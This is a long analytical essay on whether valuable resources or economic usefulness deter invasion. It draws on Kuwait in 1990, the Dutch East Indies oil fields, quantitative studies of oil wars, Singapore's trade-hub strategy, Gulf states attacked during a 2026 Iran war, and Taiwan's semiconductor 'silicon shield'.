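Kuwait could help or harm Iraq because it was one of Iraq's creditors and was pumping more oil than its OPEC quota allowed, which kept the price down. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), a study based partly on Iraqi records, describes how Iraq asked for relief. In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait's emir to forgive an $8 billion debt and grant another $10 billion for reconstruction, but he refused. In February Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, reportedly told other Arab leaders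 that he needed $30 billion from the Gulf states and that "if they don't give it to me, I will know how to take it." In July Kuwait promised to respect its quota, but days later its oil minister announced that the country would pump as much as it liked from October.

Iraqi officials drew up one plan to take two Kuwaiti islands and a strip of land no more than 50 kilometres deep, and another to take the whole country. Saddam favoured the smaller operation until late July, but on 2 August his army overran Kuwait in about a day.

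The study argues that Saddam was more concerned about threats to Iraq than about money, although the dispute looks like a failed bargain in which Kuwait refused to pay for peace. He believed that the collapse of Soviet power had left the United States free to dominate the Gulf, that Israel was about to bomb Iraq's weapons plants, and that Kuwait was deliberately weakening the Iraqi economy as part of the same plot. Several foreign governments, including Israel's, concluded that his fear was sincere. If the study is right, a payment from Kuwait might have delayed an invasion only briefly, because it would not have removed the danger he saw.

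Some of the evidence is what Saddam told visitors after the invasion, when he had good reason to present it as self-defence. His fear of America is also hard to separate from oil, since he thought the plot worked by lowering the oil price. Wafiq al-Samarrai, an Iraqi intelligence officer, later said that Saddam turned on Kuwait largely because he feared an Israeli strike, but also to escape Iraq's economic troubles.

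The countries that bought Gulf oil did not deter the attack. On 24 July a State Department spokeswoman said that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait and no special commitment to its security, and another official repeated this to Congress two days before the invasion (MERIP's *Washington Watch* 1991). Congressman Lee Hamilton later said that such statements had invited Saddam to attack. But the study of Iraqi records finds that Saddam did not expect the United States to tolerate the invasion. If so, a clearer promise to defend Kuwait might have achieved less than Hamilton supposed, and Saddam invaded even though he probably saw that the need for Gulf oil might lead the United States to send an army.

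Kuwait's oil did help bring the army that freed it. President George H. W. Bush's secret directive of 20 August 1990 named access to oil among the vital American interests in the Gulf, alongside the security of friendly states. E-International Relations' *Policy Failure and Unipolarity on the Eve of Operation Desert Storm* notes that most of the rich countries in the American-led coalition imported a very large share of their oil. Its claim that Saddam would otherwise have controlled most of the world's oil is exaggerated, since Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of known reserves. But his army also stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had more than the two combined. Governments had other reasons to act, including the danger of letting one member of the United Nations annex another, so nobody can say whether they would have sent half a million soldiers to free a country without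 oil.

The coalition drove Iraq out in February 1991. During the seven-month occupation, Iraqi troops had killed hundreds of people, looted the country and taken away some 600 prisoners who never came home. Most of Kuwait's large Palestinian community left or was driven out, much of it after the liberation, when many Kuwaitis accused Palestinians of siding with Iraq. Iraq finished paying compensation in 2022. Kuwait and other claimants received $52.4 billion in total, nearly three times what Iraq had asked the emir for in January 1990.

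### What demolition achieved in the Dutch East Indies

As they withdrew, Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. They had had months to prepare. The defenders of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had much less time to prepare in 1942, when they tried to keep an invader from getting the oil.

Before the war, Japan bought about 55 percent of its oil from the United States and 25 percent from the Dutch East Indies, according to the reference site Country Studies. In 1940, after Germany had occupied the Netherlands, Japan demanded that the colony deliver fixed quantities of oil. When the Americans and the Dutch cut off its oil in the summer of 1941, Japan decided to take the colony's oil fields. Its planners knew the defenders would try to wreck the fields and relied on surprise to prevent it. Japan dropped paratroopers near the refineries at Palembang in Sumatra.

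The Japanese threatened reprisals if the small Dutch garrison at Balikpapan, an oil port on Borneo, did not surrender. The Dutch destroyed the oil installations anyway, and Japanese troops later killed about eighty prisoners and civilians there. The case shows that defenders will sometimes carry out a demolition threat, even when they face reprisals. The decision may have been easier for the Dutch because they were defending a colony, where many of the people who would lose their jobs were Indonesian.

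In January 1942 Dutch officials in London claimed that their troops on the island of Tarakan had held on until the oil wells were "completely destroyed" (United Press Association's *A Grave Loss*). A year later the American navy secretary, Frank Knox, admitted that some installations in the Dutch East Indies had survived and that Japan was undoubtedly using them (*East Indies Oil*, a newspaper report). Goralski and Freeburg describe the damage at the main refineries, including one in British-protected northern Borneo.

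| Refinery | Damage | When it worked again |
|---|---|---|
| Pladjoe, Sumatra | Minor | After three months, at times above its prewar output |
| Balikpapan, Borneo | Pumps, instruments and other equipment lost | Partly by September 1942 |
| Pangkalanbrandan, Sumatra | Pumps, instruments and other equipment lost | Partly by September 1942 |
| Sungai Gerong, Sumatra | More thorough | January 1943 |
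| Lutong, northern Borneo | Apparently beyond repair | After more than two years |

The East Indies oil fields had produced 180,000 barrels a day in 1940. A year after taking the first of them, Japan had restored 70 percent of the region's prewar output, and in 1943 production averaged 136,000 barrels a day. Japan achieved this even though an American submarine sank the liner *Taiyo Maru* in May 1942, drowning 780 of the oil experts and technicians on board. To replace them, Japan sent 4,000 workers south, about 70 percent of the workforce of its own small oil industry. Oil output in Japan then fell by 10 percent.

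Japan entered the war expecting its oil stocks to last two years, so it could wait for most of these repairs. To deter a buyer with such stocks, the threatened demolition has to cause damage that would take longer to repair than the stocks would last. The defenders might have caused that much damage if they had wrecked every refinery as thoroughly as the one at Lutong, but retreating troops with a few days to work seldom did so.

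Japan found it harder to ship the oil home than to produce it. In 1943 its forces used 96,000 barrels a day within Southeast Asia, which left 40,000 to ship. *Financial History* (2020) explains that the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, declared the oil problem solved while tankers still had to carry the oil past American submarines. By early 1945 submarines and aircraft had sunk so many tankers that almost none arrived. An invader may well restore a weak state's wells and still lose the oil at sea, but this depends on the invader's other enemies rather than on anything the supplier can threaten.

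The people of the East Indies gained nothing from Japan's need for their oil. Japan conscripted huge numbers of them as labourers, and many died. The economic historian Pierre van der Eng finds in *Food Supply in Java during War and Decolonisation, 1940-1950* that Java had enough food when the Japanese attacked, but supply per person had fallen very low by 1944 and stayed there until 1948.

### How often do states fight for oil?

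Oil leads to war less often than people would probably think if they looked only at famous invasions. Two studies of larger numbers of conflicts have come to rather different conclusions.

*The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) begins with a model in which war can move the border between two countries. Oil near the border is more likely to change hands than oil deep inside a country. If only one neighbour has oil, the other can gain some by fighting and has none to lose, so conflict is more likely, especially if the oil is close to the border. If both have oil near the border, each risks losing its own by starting a war. The model predicts that conflict is most likely where one country's oil lies close to the border and the other has none or has it only far from the border.

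"The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars" compares the distance of oil fields from the borders between pairs of countries with armed conflicts since the Second World War. Where only one country had oil and it was very near the border, conflict in a given year was more than three times as likely as between countries without oil. Where the oil was far from the border, the risk was not clearly higher than between countries without oil.

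The role of distance makes these results more convincing than a simple link between oil and war. Oil wealth lets countries buy weapons, which could itself cause conflict, but there is no obvious reason why that effect should depend on how far the wells are from the border. Governments may still look for oil in disputed areas to strengthen their claims, in which case the dispute came first. A tripled risk can also remain small. If two countries without oil clash in 2 years out of 100, a pair with oil at the border would clash in a little more than 6.

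Meierding (2020), in *The Oil Wars Myth*, examined what leaders were trying to achieve in conflicts linked to oil, including both world wars, the wars over Iraq and Kuwait, and the Chaco War of 1932–35 between Bolivia and Paraguay. Her shorter article, *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (2020), counts 180 conflicts between countries from 1912 to 2010 over territory that had oil or gas, or was believed to. In about 20 of them, one side was trying to get the oil. All of those were brief and minor, and most caused no deaths.

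Meierding found no "classic oil war", meaning a major conflict that a country starts to get oil. She treats Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as the only "oil gambit", an attack by a government that believes its survival is at stake, and she thinks Saddam's fear of the United States mattered more than greed. Japan's seizure of the East Indies was an "oil campaign", launched during a war that had begun for other reasons.

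Meierding argues that oil wars are rare because a conqueror would bear the burden of invasion and occupation, face punishment by other countries, and lose the foreign companies whose money and skills the fields require. In the book's conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she adds that spices, gold, salt and iron provoked more conquest in earlier centuries than oil has since. By 1912, when oil became valuable enough to fight over, nationalism had made foreign rule harder to impose, and other states were more likely to object to conquest. Neither of these protected the Bandanese from the Dutch. Modern buyers can also usually find another seller, and Meierding expects this to become easier as the number of oil producers grows.

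The United States' decision not to seize Middle Eastern oil fields in 1975 supports her explanation. It considered doing so after an embargo by Arab exporters and a steep rise in prices, but the Ford administration decided that it would not be worthwhile, Meierding writes. A study prepared for Congress that year warned that American troops would have to capture the installations intact, repair any damage quickly, run the fields without the owners' help and protect the tankers, and it judged the prospects poor. The United States was able to attack, and possible sabotage was among its reasons for holding back. It could also still buy the oil, though at a painful price.

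Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from what they count. The economists' data include clashes far short of war, and most of Meierding's 20 cases were also clashes of this kind. Border clashes can therefore increase threefold even if hardly any country conquers another for its oil.

Meierding and the economists disagree about how much conflict oil causes. If oil near a border triples the risk, roughly two thirds of the clashes between such neighbours would not have happened without it. Meierding finds an attempt to gain oil in only about one conflict in nine. The comparison is crude, because the economists' estimate applies to countries with oil at the border, while her list includes any fighting in territory with oil, even the world wars. She would also object to the economists' method, because in her view a correlation cannot show whether countries fought for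 the oil or merely fought where there was some.

That is a reasonable objection, though her approach has a similar weakness. It depends on records of what leaders wanted, and leaders have reasons to talk about honour or security instead of oil. She also sets a demanding standard by separating wars for oil from campaigns for oil within wars that started for other reasons. The distinction makes sense for studying what causes wars, but it matters much less to a small state wondering whether its oil will attract an army. Japan's war with China began over other things, but Japanese troops went to Borneo and Sumatra for the oil.

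Neither study provides much information about Romania, where Germany sent troops by agreement, or about governments that use force to change an oil-producing country's leadership without taking its territory. Meierding lists this use of force among the links between oil and war that her findings do not rule out.

### Venezuela and Greenland in 2026

Leaders sometimes say openly that they want a resource. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. President Donald Trump told reporters that day that large American oil companies would enter the country and spend billions of dollars repairing its oil industry. In December he had demanded that Venezuela return oil, land and other assets that he said it had stolen from the United States. His statements show that he wanted to gain from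 Venezuela's oil, but not that oil was the main reason for the raid or that he would have left Maduro alone if Venezuela had had no oil.

Donald Trump and one of his senior advisers have given conflicting reasons for wanting Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. In January 2025 Mike Waltz, then Trump's incoming national security adviser, cited critical minerals, oil and gas as well as national security. That December Trump said the United States needed the island for national security, not for minerals. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would not use force to get it.

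### What the occupied places had in common

The attackers in Banda, Romania, Iran and Kuwait all wanted some control over the resource that they could not have gained by buying it. The Dutch company wanted to exclude other buyers, Germany wanted to keep Britain and the Soviet Union away from Romania's wells, and the Allies feared German influence in Iran. Saddam wanted Kuwait to pump less. A lower price would not have changed any of these motives, although a large enough payment might have postponed the attack on Kuwait.

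The assets were also easy to take over. Nutmeg trees, oil wells and railway tracks stay where they are, and the new owner can bring in workers or keep the old ones. This agrees with Liberman's finding that a ruthless conqueror can extract a lot from an occupied economy. The Swiss franc, by contrast, depended on the trust of foreigners.

None of the four could resist much, and nobody nearby was both willing and able to defend them when the troops arrived. Romania's guarantors had been defeated or were too far away, and Iran's two powerful neighbours, which had often balanced each other, invaded together. A powerful ally eventually freed Kuwait, but only after seven months.

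The inhabitants' fate afterwards depended a good deal on whether the occupier needed them. Germany wanted Romania's army and a working government in Bucharest, so Antonescu could still argue about prices. The Dutch company, by contrast, needed almost none of the Bandanese.

Sweden shared most of these weaknesses in 1940, but once German troops held Norway, Germany already had most of the control over Swedish ore that invading Sweden would have given it.

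## Is Singapore safer because trade runs through it?

Singapore has no ore or oil for a stronger power to seize. Its six million people earn their living largely by serving foreign ships, companies and investors. Its leaders have argued since the early 1970s that a small country survives by making itself useful to the rest of the world, and no army has invaded Singapore since it became independent in 1965. But Singapore has also kept a large conscript army, so it is hard to tell how much of its safety came from trade.

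### The doctrine of relevance

The founding text is "Singapore: Global City", a speech that the foreign minister, S. Rajaratnam, gave to the Singapore Press Club in February 1972. Many people had expected Singapore to suffer economic decay and political unrest after it separated from Malaysia. In the extracts printed in Mothership's *After separation, many said that S'pore wouldn't make it* (2025), Rajaratnam sought to explain why it had not. Singapore had long been an entrepôt, a port where merchants collect a region's goods and ship them on. He expected this role to shrink and wanted the city to trade with the whole world instead, so that its lack of land, raw materials and domestic customers would no longer be fatal. He pointed out that the number of ships calling at Singapore had more than doubled in the ten years before 1970, and that their cargo had trebled.

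Rajaratnam concluded that Singapore would survive because it had made itself part of a growing world economy. Singapore would collapse if that economy did, but he thought this hardly likely. His conclusion concerns economic survival and the political stability that comes with it, not whether an attacker would hold back for fear of losing the port. Heng (2012) wrote in the Straits Times that events had vindicated Rajaratnam's speech on numerous counts. Singapore's prosperity was good evidence for the economic argument, but it did not show whether trade deters attack.

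Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, said in *MM Lee Kuan Yew at the S. Rajaratnam Lecture 2009* that Singapore must make itself relevant so that other countries have an interest in its survival. But he denied that Singapore was indispensable. Small countries, he said, "perform no vital or irreplaceable functions in the international system", and investors could always choose Singapore's larger neighbours. It therefore had to keep finding new ways to be useful.

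Singapore was also useful in ways that had little to do with trade. Lee Kuan Yew recalled that the Chinese media used to berate Singapore as a lackey of American imperialism. Relations changed after Deng Xiaoping visited in 1978, and between 1996 and 2009 Singapore trained more than 16,000 Chinese officials. According to the Singapore Institute of International Affairs' *All the world was his stage*, the diplomat Bilahari Kausikan thought Lee's frankness was useful too, because Lee said things that leaders of larger countries could not prudently say.

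Relevance in this sense is much weaker than indispensability. Many countries have some reason to want Singapore to survive, but few would suffer badly for long without it. A modest interest may be enough for them to protest diplomatically or cast a vote at the United Nations, but probably not to go to war.

### A hub's customers can leave

The port of Singapore handled about 44.7 million standard containers in 2025, up from 41.1 million in 2024. Only Shanghai handles more. Most of these containers arrive on one ship and leave on another. Foreign investment in Singapore was about $140 billion in 2024, more than in any other economy except the United States, though some of it only passed through holding companies on its way elsewhere.

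Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in July 2026 that the country's trade is worth more than three times its GDP (*Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's interview*, Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The ratio can be so high because trade statistics count the full value of goods when they arrive and again when they leave, while GDP includes only the value Singapore adds. This ratio measures how much Singapore needs other countries, but doesn't show how much they need it.

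Unlike a mine's customers, who have to come to the ore, a port's customers can go to another port. Shipping lines use a hub largely because other lines do. A hub with direct services to ten ports can connect 45 pairs of them (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If two of those services leave, it can connect only 28 pairs. It loses a fifth of its services but more than a third of its connections, which gives the remaining lines less reason to stay. Because the lines depend on each other in this way, a successful hub is hard to displace in peacetime but could empty quickly in a war.

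An invader of Singapore would capture the port's quays, cranes and fuel tanks, but most of the ships would go elsewhere. The invader would therefore gain less than it would by seizing a mine of the same value, which helps to protect Singapore. But because the ships can go elsewhere, the countries that use the port also have less reason to fight for it.

The nearest alternative to Singapore's port is Tanjung Pelepas, across the water in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Danish shipping line Maersk moved its regional hub there from Singapore in 2000, and the Taiwanese line Evergreen followed in 2002. In 2025 Maersk and the German line Hapag-Lloyd made Tanjung Pelepas a hub of their new joint network. Shippers could also use Port Klang, near Kuala Lumpur. The two Malaysian ports together handled about 27 million containers in 2024, so they could not quickly absorb all of Singapore's traffic,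 but there are other ports farther away that shippers could use.

The chokepoint is the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, a narrow waterway that Singapore shares with Malaysia and Indonesia. Ships can sail through it without stopping at Singapore. If fighting closed it, they could go through Indonesia's Sunda or Lombok straits instead, which would add a few days to a voyage from the Persian Gulf to Japan.

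Singapore's factories would be harder to replace than its port, because a chip plant takes years to build, while a shipping line can change its port of call in weeks. Balakrishnan says Singapore makes about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and about 20 percent of the equipment for making them.

### The port that Japan captured

Britain valued Singapore enough to fight for it in the Second World War but lacked the forces to hold it. The island was already one of Asia's great ports when Japan attacked Malaya in December 1941. Much of Malaya's rubber and tin passed through it, earning Britain dollars it badly needed, and Britain had built a huge naval base there. British plans relied on sending a fleet if Japan attacked, but Britain was also fighting Germany and Italy and could spare only two large warships, which Japanese aircraft sank on the third day of the campaign. The Japanese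 army came down the Malay Peninsula and took Singapore on 15 February 1942, along with some 80,000 prisoners.

Japan wanted Singapore as a base on the sea route to the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and it wanted to deny that base to Britain. It had little interest in Singapore's business with the rest of the world. Retreating troops burned fuel and damaged the docks, but Japanese engineers repaired much of the naval base and used it. Trade did not recover in the same way, because many of the port's main customers were at war with Japan. Food ran short and the occupation currency became almost worthless. In the first weeks of the occupation, Japanese troops killed at least 5,000 Chinese men, and perhaps several times as many.

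Japan's conquest of Singapore destroyed most of the trade, as one would expect of a hub, but the prospect of that loss did not deter Japan. An attacker may want Singapore for its position beside the strait, which the attacker would still hold if ships moved to other ports.

### An army beside the port

President Sukarno of Indonesia opposed the creation of Malaysia, which Singapore joined in September 1963, and began a campaign of raids, sabotage and boycott known as *Konfrontasi* (confrontation). The campaign was a partial test of whether trade protected Singapore. Much Indonesian rubber went to market through Singapore, so the boycott hurt Indonesia too, though smugglers kept some of the trade going. In March 1965 Indonesian saboteurs bombed an office building in Singapore, killing three people. The campaign ended in 1966, after Sukarno lost power to General Suharto.

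Sukarno had been willing to lose access to Singapore's port even though Indonesia used it. He never tried to invade the island, but tens of thousands of British and other Commonwealth troops were in the region, so his restraint is poor evidence that the port protected Singapore.

Singapore introduced conscription in 1967, as Britain prepared to withdraw. Young men serve for about two years and then train as reservists. The government planned to spend S$23.4 billion on defence in 2025, about 3 percent of GDP, and for years it has spent more than either of its much larger neighbours, Malaysia and Indonesia. American ships and aircraft have used bases in Singapore under a 1990 agreement, which the two governments extended in 2019 until 2035.

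Singapore's leaders credit military force for much of the country's safety. Lee called the armed forces "an insurance in an uncertain world". Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in his 2025 S Rajaratnam Lecture that the American intervention in Vietnam had given Singapore time to develop, and that the American security umbrella later kept Asia stable.

For most of its independence, Singapore has had both an army and a trade that would be hard to capture, so its survival cannot show which mattered more. No government is known to have planned to invade Singapore and given up because it would have lost the trade. The clearest protection trade has given the country is indirect, since it has paid for the army.

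### Water from Johor

Singapore depends on Malaysia for water. Under a 1962 agreement, it may take up to 250 million gallons a day from the Johor River until 2061, which is more than half of what it uses. Around the time Singapore separated from Malaysia, Malaysia's prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, told the British high commissioner that Malaysia could pressure Singapore by threatening to turn off the water.

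In *Speech by Senior Minister Professor S Jayakumar at the S Rajaratnam Lecture* (2010), the former foreign minister S. Jayakumar recalls that Lee interviewed him for a diplomatic post in 1970. Aides kept interrupting with messages about a dispute over the water agreements. Lee used the dispute to illustrate the country's foreign policy challenges and told Jayakumar that a breach of the agreements would be "a very serious matter for us".

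Lee wrote in his memoirs that he had told Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad that Singapore would send in troops to restore its water supply if Malaysia cut it off. Copeland's theory would predict this of a country that fears losing a supply it cannot do without. Singapore's need for water gave its larger neighbour a reason to worry about an attack.

Singapore has since reduced its dependence by building reservoirs, recycling waste water and desalinating seawater, and it aims to be self-sufficient in water by 2061. Malaysia has never cut off the supply. That may be because of Lee's threat, but Malaysia also had a treaty to honour, Johor buys some of the treated water back, and hundreds of thousands of Malaysians work in Singapore.

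### Relevance in a time of tariffs

In his 2025 lecture, Wong warned that governments now see interdependence as a vulnerability. He described a trilemma in which economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition cannot all exist together. When rivalry faded after the Cold War, countries could trade freely and still feel secure. Now that rivalry has returned, they are moving production home to regain that security. *Lecture by Singapore's Ambassador for Climate Action*, from the National Climate Change Secretariat, traces the loss of confidence in interdependence through the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which exposed a different kind of dependence.

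This trend is particularly dangerous for a hub. Like a mine, a hub loses business when its customers find another supplier, but it also loses business when two other countries stop trading with each other. When Wong spoke in April 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125 percent. He expected trade between the two countries to stop at those rates. The United States and China lowered the tariffs a few weeks later, and Singapore's container traffic grew that year.

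Singapore's usefulness to the United States did not exempt it from tariffs. Oxford Analytica's *The city-state is increasingly wary of the threat posed by heightened competition* reports that the Trump administration imposed a 10 percent tariff on imports from Singapore, even though Singapore had a trade deficit with the United States. The rate was still the lowest in the scheme.

Singapore also has to satisfy two rivals, much like the neutrals in Golson's model. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and companies could use Singapore to get around the rules. Balakrishnan says Singapore will not enforce American export controls, but will not let companies use it to evade their obligations in their home countries. He also says it will refuse to choose between the two powers.

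"Our greatest fear is irrelevance," Balakrishnan said in the same interview. He said one reason to promote American trade and investment is to remind voters in both countries that the United States has a stake in the region and therefore a reason to stay. But a year earlier, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Minister Vivian Balakrishnan*, he had said that a small city-state is never safe. Wong was blunter about the limits of such a stake, saying that if anyone threatened Singapore, "no one will come to our rescue".

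### The Gulf states in 2026

The small Gulf states had given foreigners an even larger stake in their survival. Qatar produced 77 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) a year, according to Mint's *Iran targets Qatar LNG hub, Saudi refinery after Israeli attack*, and was the world's second-largest exporter. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) exported oil and was a hub for shipping, aviation and finance. Both countries hosted American forces.

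On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and fired thousands of missiles and drones at its Arab neighbours (Ynet, *Iran missiles hit Qatar's 'gas city' and Saudi field, causing significant damage*). In March, after Israel struck the gas field that Iran shares with Qatar, Iran fired five ballistic missiles at Qatar. Air defences stopped four, but the fifth hit Ras Laffan, the centre of Qatar's LNG industry. So much production on a single site is hard to protect, because one missile can do serious damage.

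Foreign investors did not deter these attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran strikes Gulf energy sites* reports damage at Ras Laffan to a large plant wholly owned by Shell, and a drone strike on a Saudi refinery partly owned by the American company Exxon. Trade with Iran did not protect the UAE either, although Iran had long bought a large share of its imports through Dubai.

*Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by MarineLink, counted at least 135 attacks by Iran and its allies on at least 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf by mid-October. Iran and its allies hit the Emirati port of Fujairah at least 19 times. The port's usefulness was a reason to attack it, because it lies outside the Strait of Hormuz and the UAE could use it to export oil despite Iran's blockade.

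Iran did not need its neighbours' oil and gas, but other countries did. By 19 March Brent crude had passed $110 a barrel, more than 50 percent above its pre-war price, according to Newsmax's *Tehran Intensifies Attacks on Gulf Energy Facilities* (2026). The Reuters investigation concludes that the ability to disrupt these supplies gave Iran leverage in its negotiations with the United States. An attacker can therefore target a country that supplies the whole world in order to put pressure on its customers.

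The American bases complicate this explanation. Iran claimed it had attacked only American interests in Qatar, but the Qatari government disputed this (Ata, 2026, *Qatar says 16 people were injured in March attacks*). Iran might have fired at Qatar and the UAE because of the bases even if neither had exported anything, but the bases would not explain why it aimed so precisely at gas-cooling equipment and oil transport systems.

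The United States came to the Gulf states' aid. An American-made Patriot air defence system stood about 3 kilometres north of Fujairah, and in March President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's whole gas field if it struck Qatar's energy plants again. Iran and its allies still went on attacking the region for months. In October, 31 LNG tankers left through the strait, the most in any month of the war, but attacks on commercial ships also reached a wartime high, affecting 37 vessels, according to Khaleej Times' *What Trump's decision to halt attacks but maintain Iran blockade means* (2026). An American-led coalition had freed Kuwait in 1991, but this time the United States had helped start the war that put the Gulf states in danger.

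Qatar was also useful as a mediator between Washington and Tehran. *Shipping attacks put Qatar's role as US-Iran mediator under strain* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how attacks that summer led to a diplomatic stand-off between Qatar and Iran. Qatar kept the role, though. In November, after Qatar's prime minister had visited Tehran and then the White House, Trump said he would hold off on new strikes at the request of Iran's neighbours, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump says Qatar, UAE, other Gulf allies prefer 'status quo'* (2026). So the Gulf states had some influence over their protector, but by then the war had lasted more than eight months.

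They also began to seek more protection closer to home. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said that Gulf states had to rebuild confidence in collective security (Ghanem, 2026, *UAE does not want new round of conflict*). *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact around the start of December.

None of the Gulf states had lost its independence by then. But Iran probably couldn't have landed an army across the Gulf while American forces were there, so the states' survival is weak evidence that the world's need for oil and gas protected them from conquest. A hub can also suffer badly without an invasion, because shipping lines, airlines and investors may leave if they think it is no longer safe.

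## Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an invasion?

Taiwan is harder to replace as a source of the most advanced computer chips than Singapore is as a shipping hub or the Gulf states are as a source of oil. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan but claims it, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The silicon shield is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters such an attack. The chips probably increase the harm an invasion would do to China. But China held off from invading for decades before the chips mattered, and no published document shows a Chinese leader holding back because of them.

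### From Addison's article to Tsai's essay

In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), a comment for the International Herald Tribune, the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan's computer hardware industry as a whole, including makers of notebook computers, deterred a Chinese attack. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison expected an attack to wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies, and thought this made American intervention "highly probable". He compared Taiwan with Kuwait, which he believed the United States had rescued in 1991 mainly for its oil. He wrote much less about what China would lose, and thought it would hesitate chiefly because an attack would also hurt American companies.

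Addison also cited the two aircraft carrier groups that the United States sent near Taiwan in 1996, when China test-fired missiles to intimidate Taiwanese voters. He took this as a sign that Washington would not let anyone disrupt the island's exports. But in 1950, long before Taiwan made chips, President Truman had sent a fleet to keep Chinese forces from crossing the strait, so the 1996 deployment is weak evidence that the United States was acting to protect trade.

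Addison expanded the argument in a 2001 book and a 2009 documentary, according to the Taipei Times (2022). He had described how other countries' needs would protect Taiwan. President Tsai Ing-wen adopted his phrase in *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy* (2021), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, but presented Taiwan as protecting its customers too. She called the chip industry a silicon shield that "allows Taiwan to protect itself and others" from authoritarian governments that try to disrupt supply chains. She gave the shield one sentence and wrote more about anti-ship missiles, military reserves and the democratic case for supporting Taiwan.

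### How many of the world's chips come from Taiwan?

Taiwan has about 21 percent of the world's chip-making capacity but makes about 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Logic chips process data, and the most advanced are made with technology labelled below 10 nanometres, where a lower number means a newer generation. *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, by the political scientist Roger Chifeng Liu, takes both percentages from a 2023 estimate by the United States International Trade Commission and puts recent estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 90 to 92 percent. One firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of Taiwan's advanced chips, which customers such as Apple and Nvidia design.

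*The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Swedish research institute ISDP, puts Taiwan's share of world semiconductor production at 60 percent. That figure is often cited but is far too high for all chips. It probably refers to contract manufacturing, in which a factory makes chips to other companies' designs.

Taiwan is indispensable mainly for the most advanced chips, which only a few firms can make and which require factories that take years to build. Several countries make the ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines, though the pandemic shortage showed that their factories cannot quickly increase output.

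### What would a war cost?

Taiwan's chip industry, its "silicon shield", may deter China from invading for two reasons. China would lose chips that its economy needs, and the United States might fight to protect its own supply. Either deterrent could work without the other.

China gets about one third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, according to Asia Times. ISDP reports that China bought 53.8 percent of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2 percent in 2020. These export shares measure how much Taiwan depends on Chinese customers rather than how much China depends on Taiwan.

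Bloomberg Economics published the best-known estimates of what a conflict would cost. In January 2024 it modelled an invasion that draws in the United States and a blockade that cuts Taiwan off from trade (The Day, *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*). MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) gives the results for both. Bloomberg's February 2026 update covers five scenarios, from war to rapprochement (Insurance Journal, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports the update's figures for individual countries.

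In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, commissioned a confidential study of what would happen if Taiwan's chip supply stopped. The New York Times reported the study's results in 2026, and Newsmax summarised them.

| Estimate | Event | World's loss | US loss | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry study, 2022 | Taiwan's chip supply stops | – | 11% | 16% |
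| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | $10 trillion, about 10% | – | – |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | $5 trillion, about 5% | – | – |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War, first year | $10.6 trillion, 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |

The industry study puts the American loss from a chip shortage alone well above Bloomberg's figure for an entire war. The two estimates evidently rest on very different assumptions, perhaps about how fast factories could find replacement chips, so neither figure is precise. The trade association also had a reason to stress the danger in 2022, when its members wanted subsidies for American factories.

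Bloomberg's totals include disrupted shipping, sanctions and falling financial markets as well as lost chip supplies. China would therefore lose a great deal by attacking Taiwan even if the island made no chips, so the $10 trillion figure does not measure how much protection the chip industry provides. Bloomberg also estimated that industries that use chips as direct inputs account for 5.6 percent of the world's output, or nearly $6 trillion a year.

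Still, a loss on this scale would make conquest a very bad investment. China's economy produces about $19 trillion a year, so an 11 percent loss would be about $2.1 trillion. Taiwan's produces about $0.9 trillion. If China captured Taiwan's economy undamaged and kept half its output each year, it would take almost five years to recover the first year's loss, not counting the cost of the fighting.

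Bloomberg's economists concluded that all sides have a strong incentive to avoid a crisis, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. American officials are less confident and point to Vladimir Putin, who invaded Ukraine despite the economic harm he could expect.

### Why captured factories might not run

Seizing the factories might not give China the output it hoped for. Chip production can involve more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and the lack of one input can stop it.

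TSMC's most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML buys lasers from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals, including the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern. The software for designing chips comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and most of it is American.

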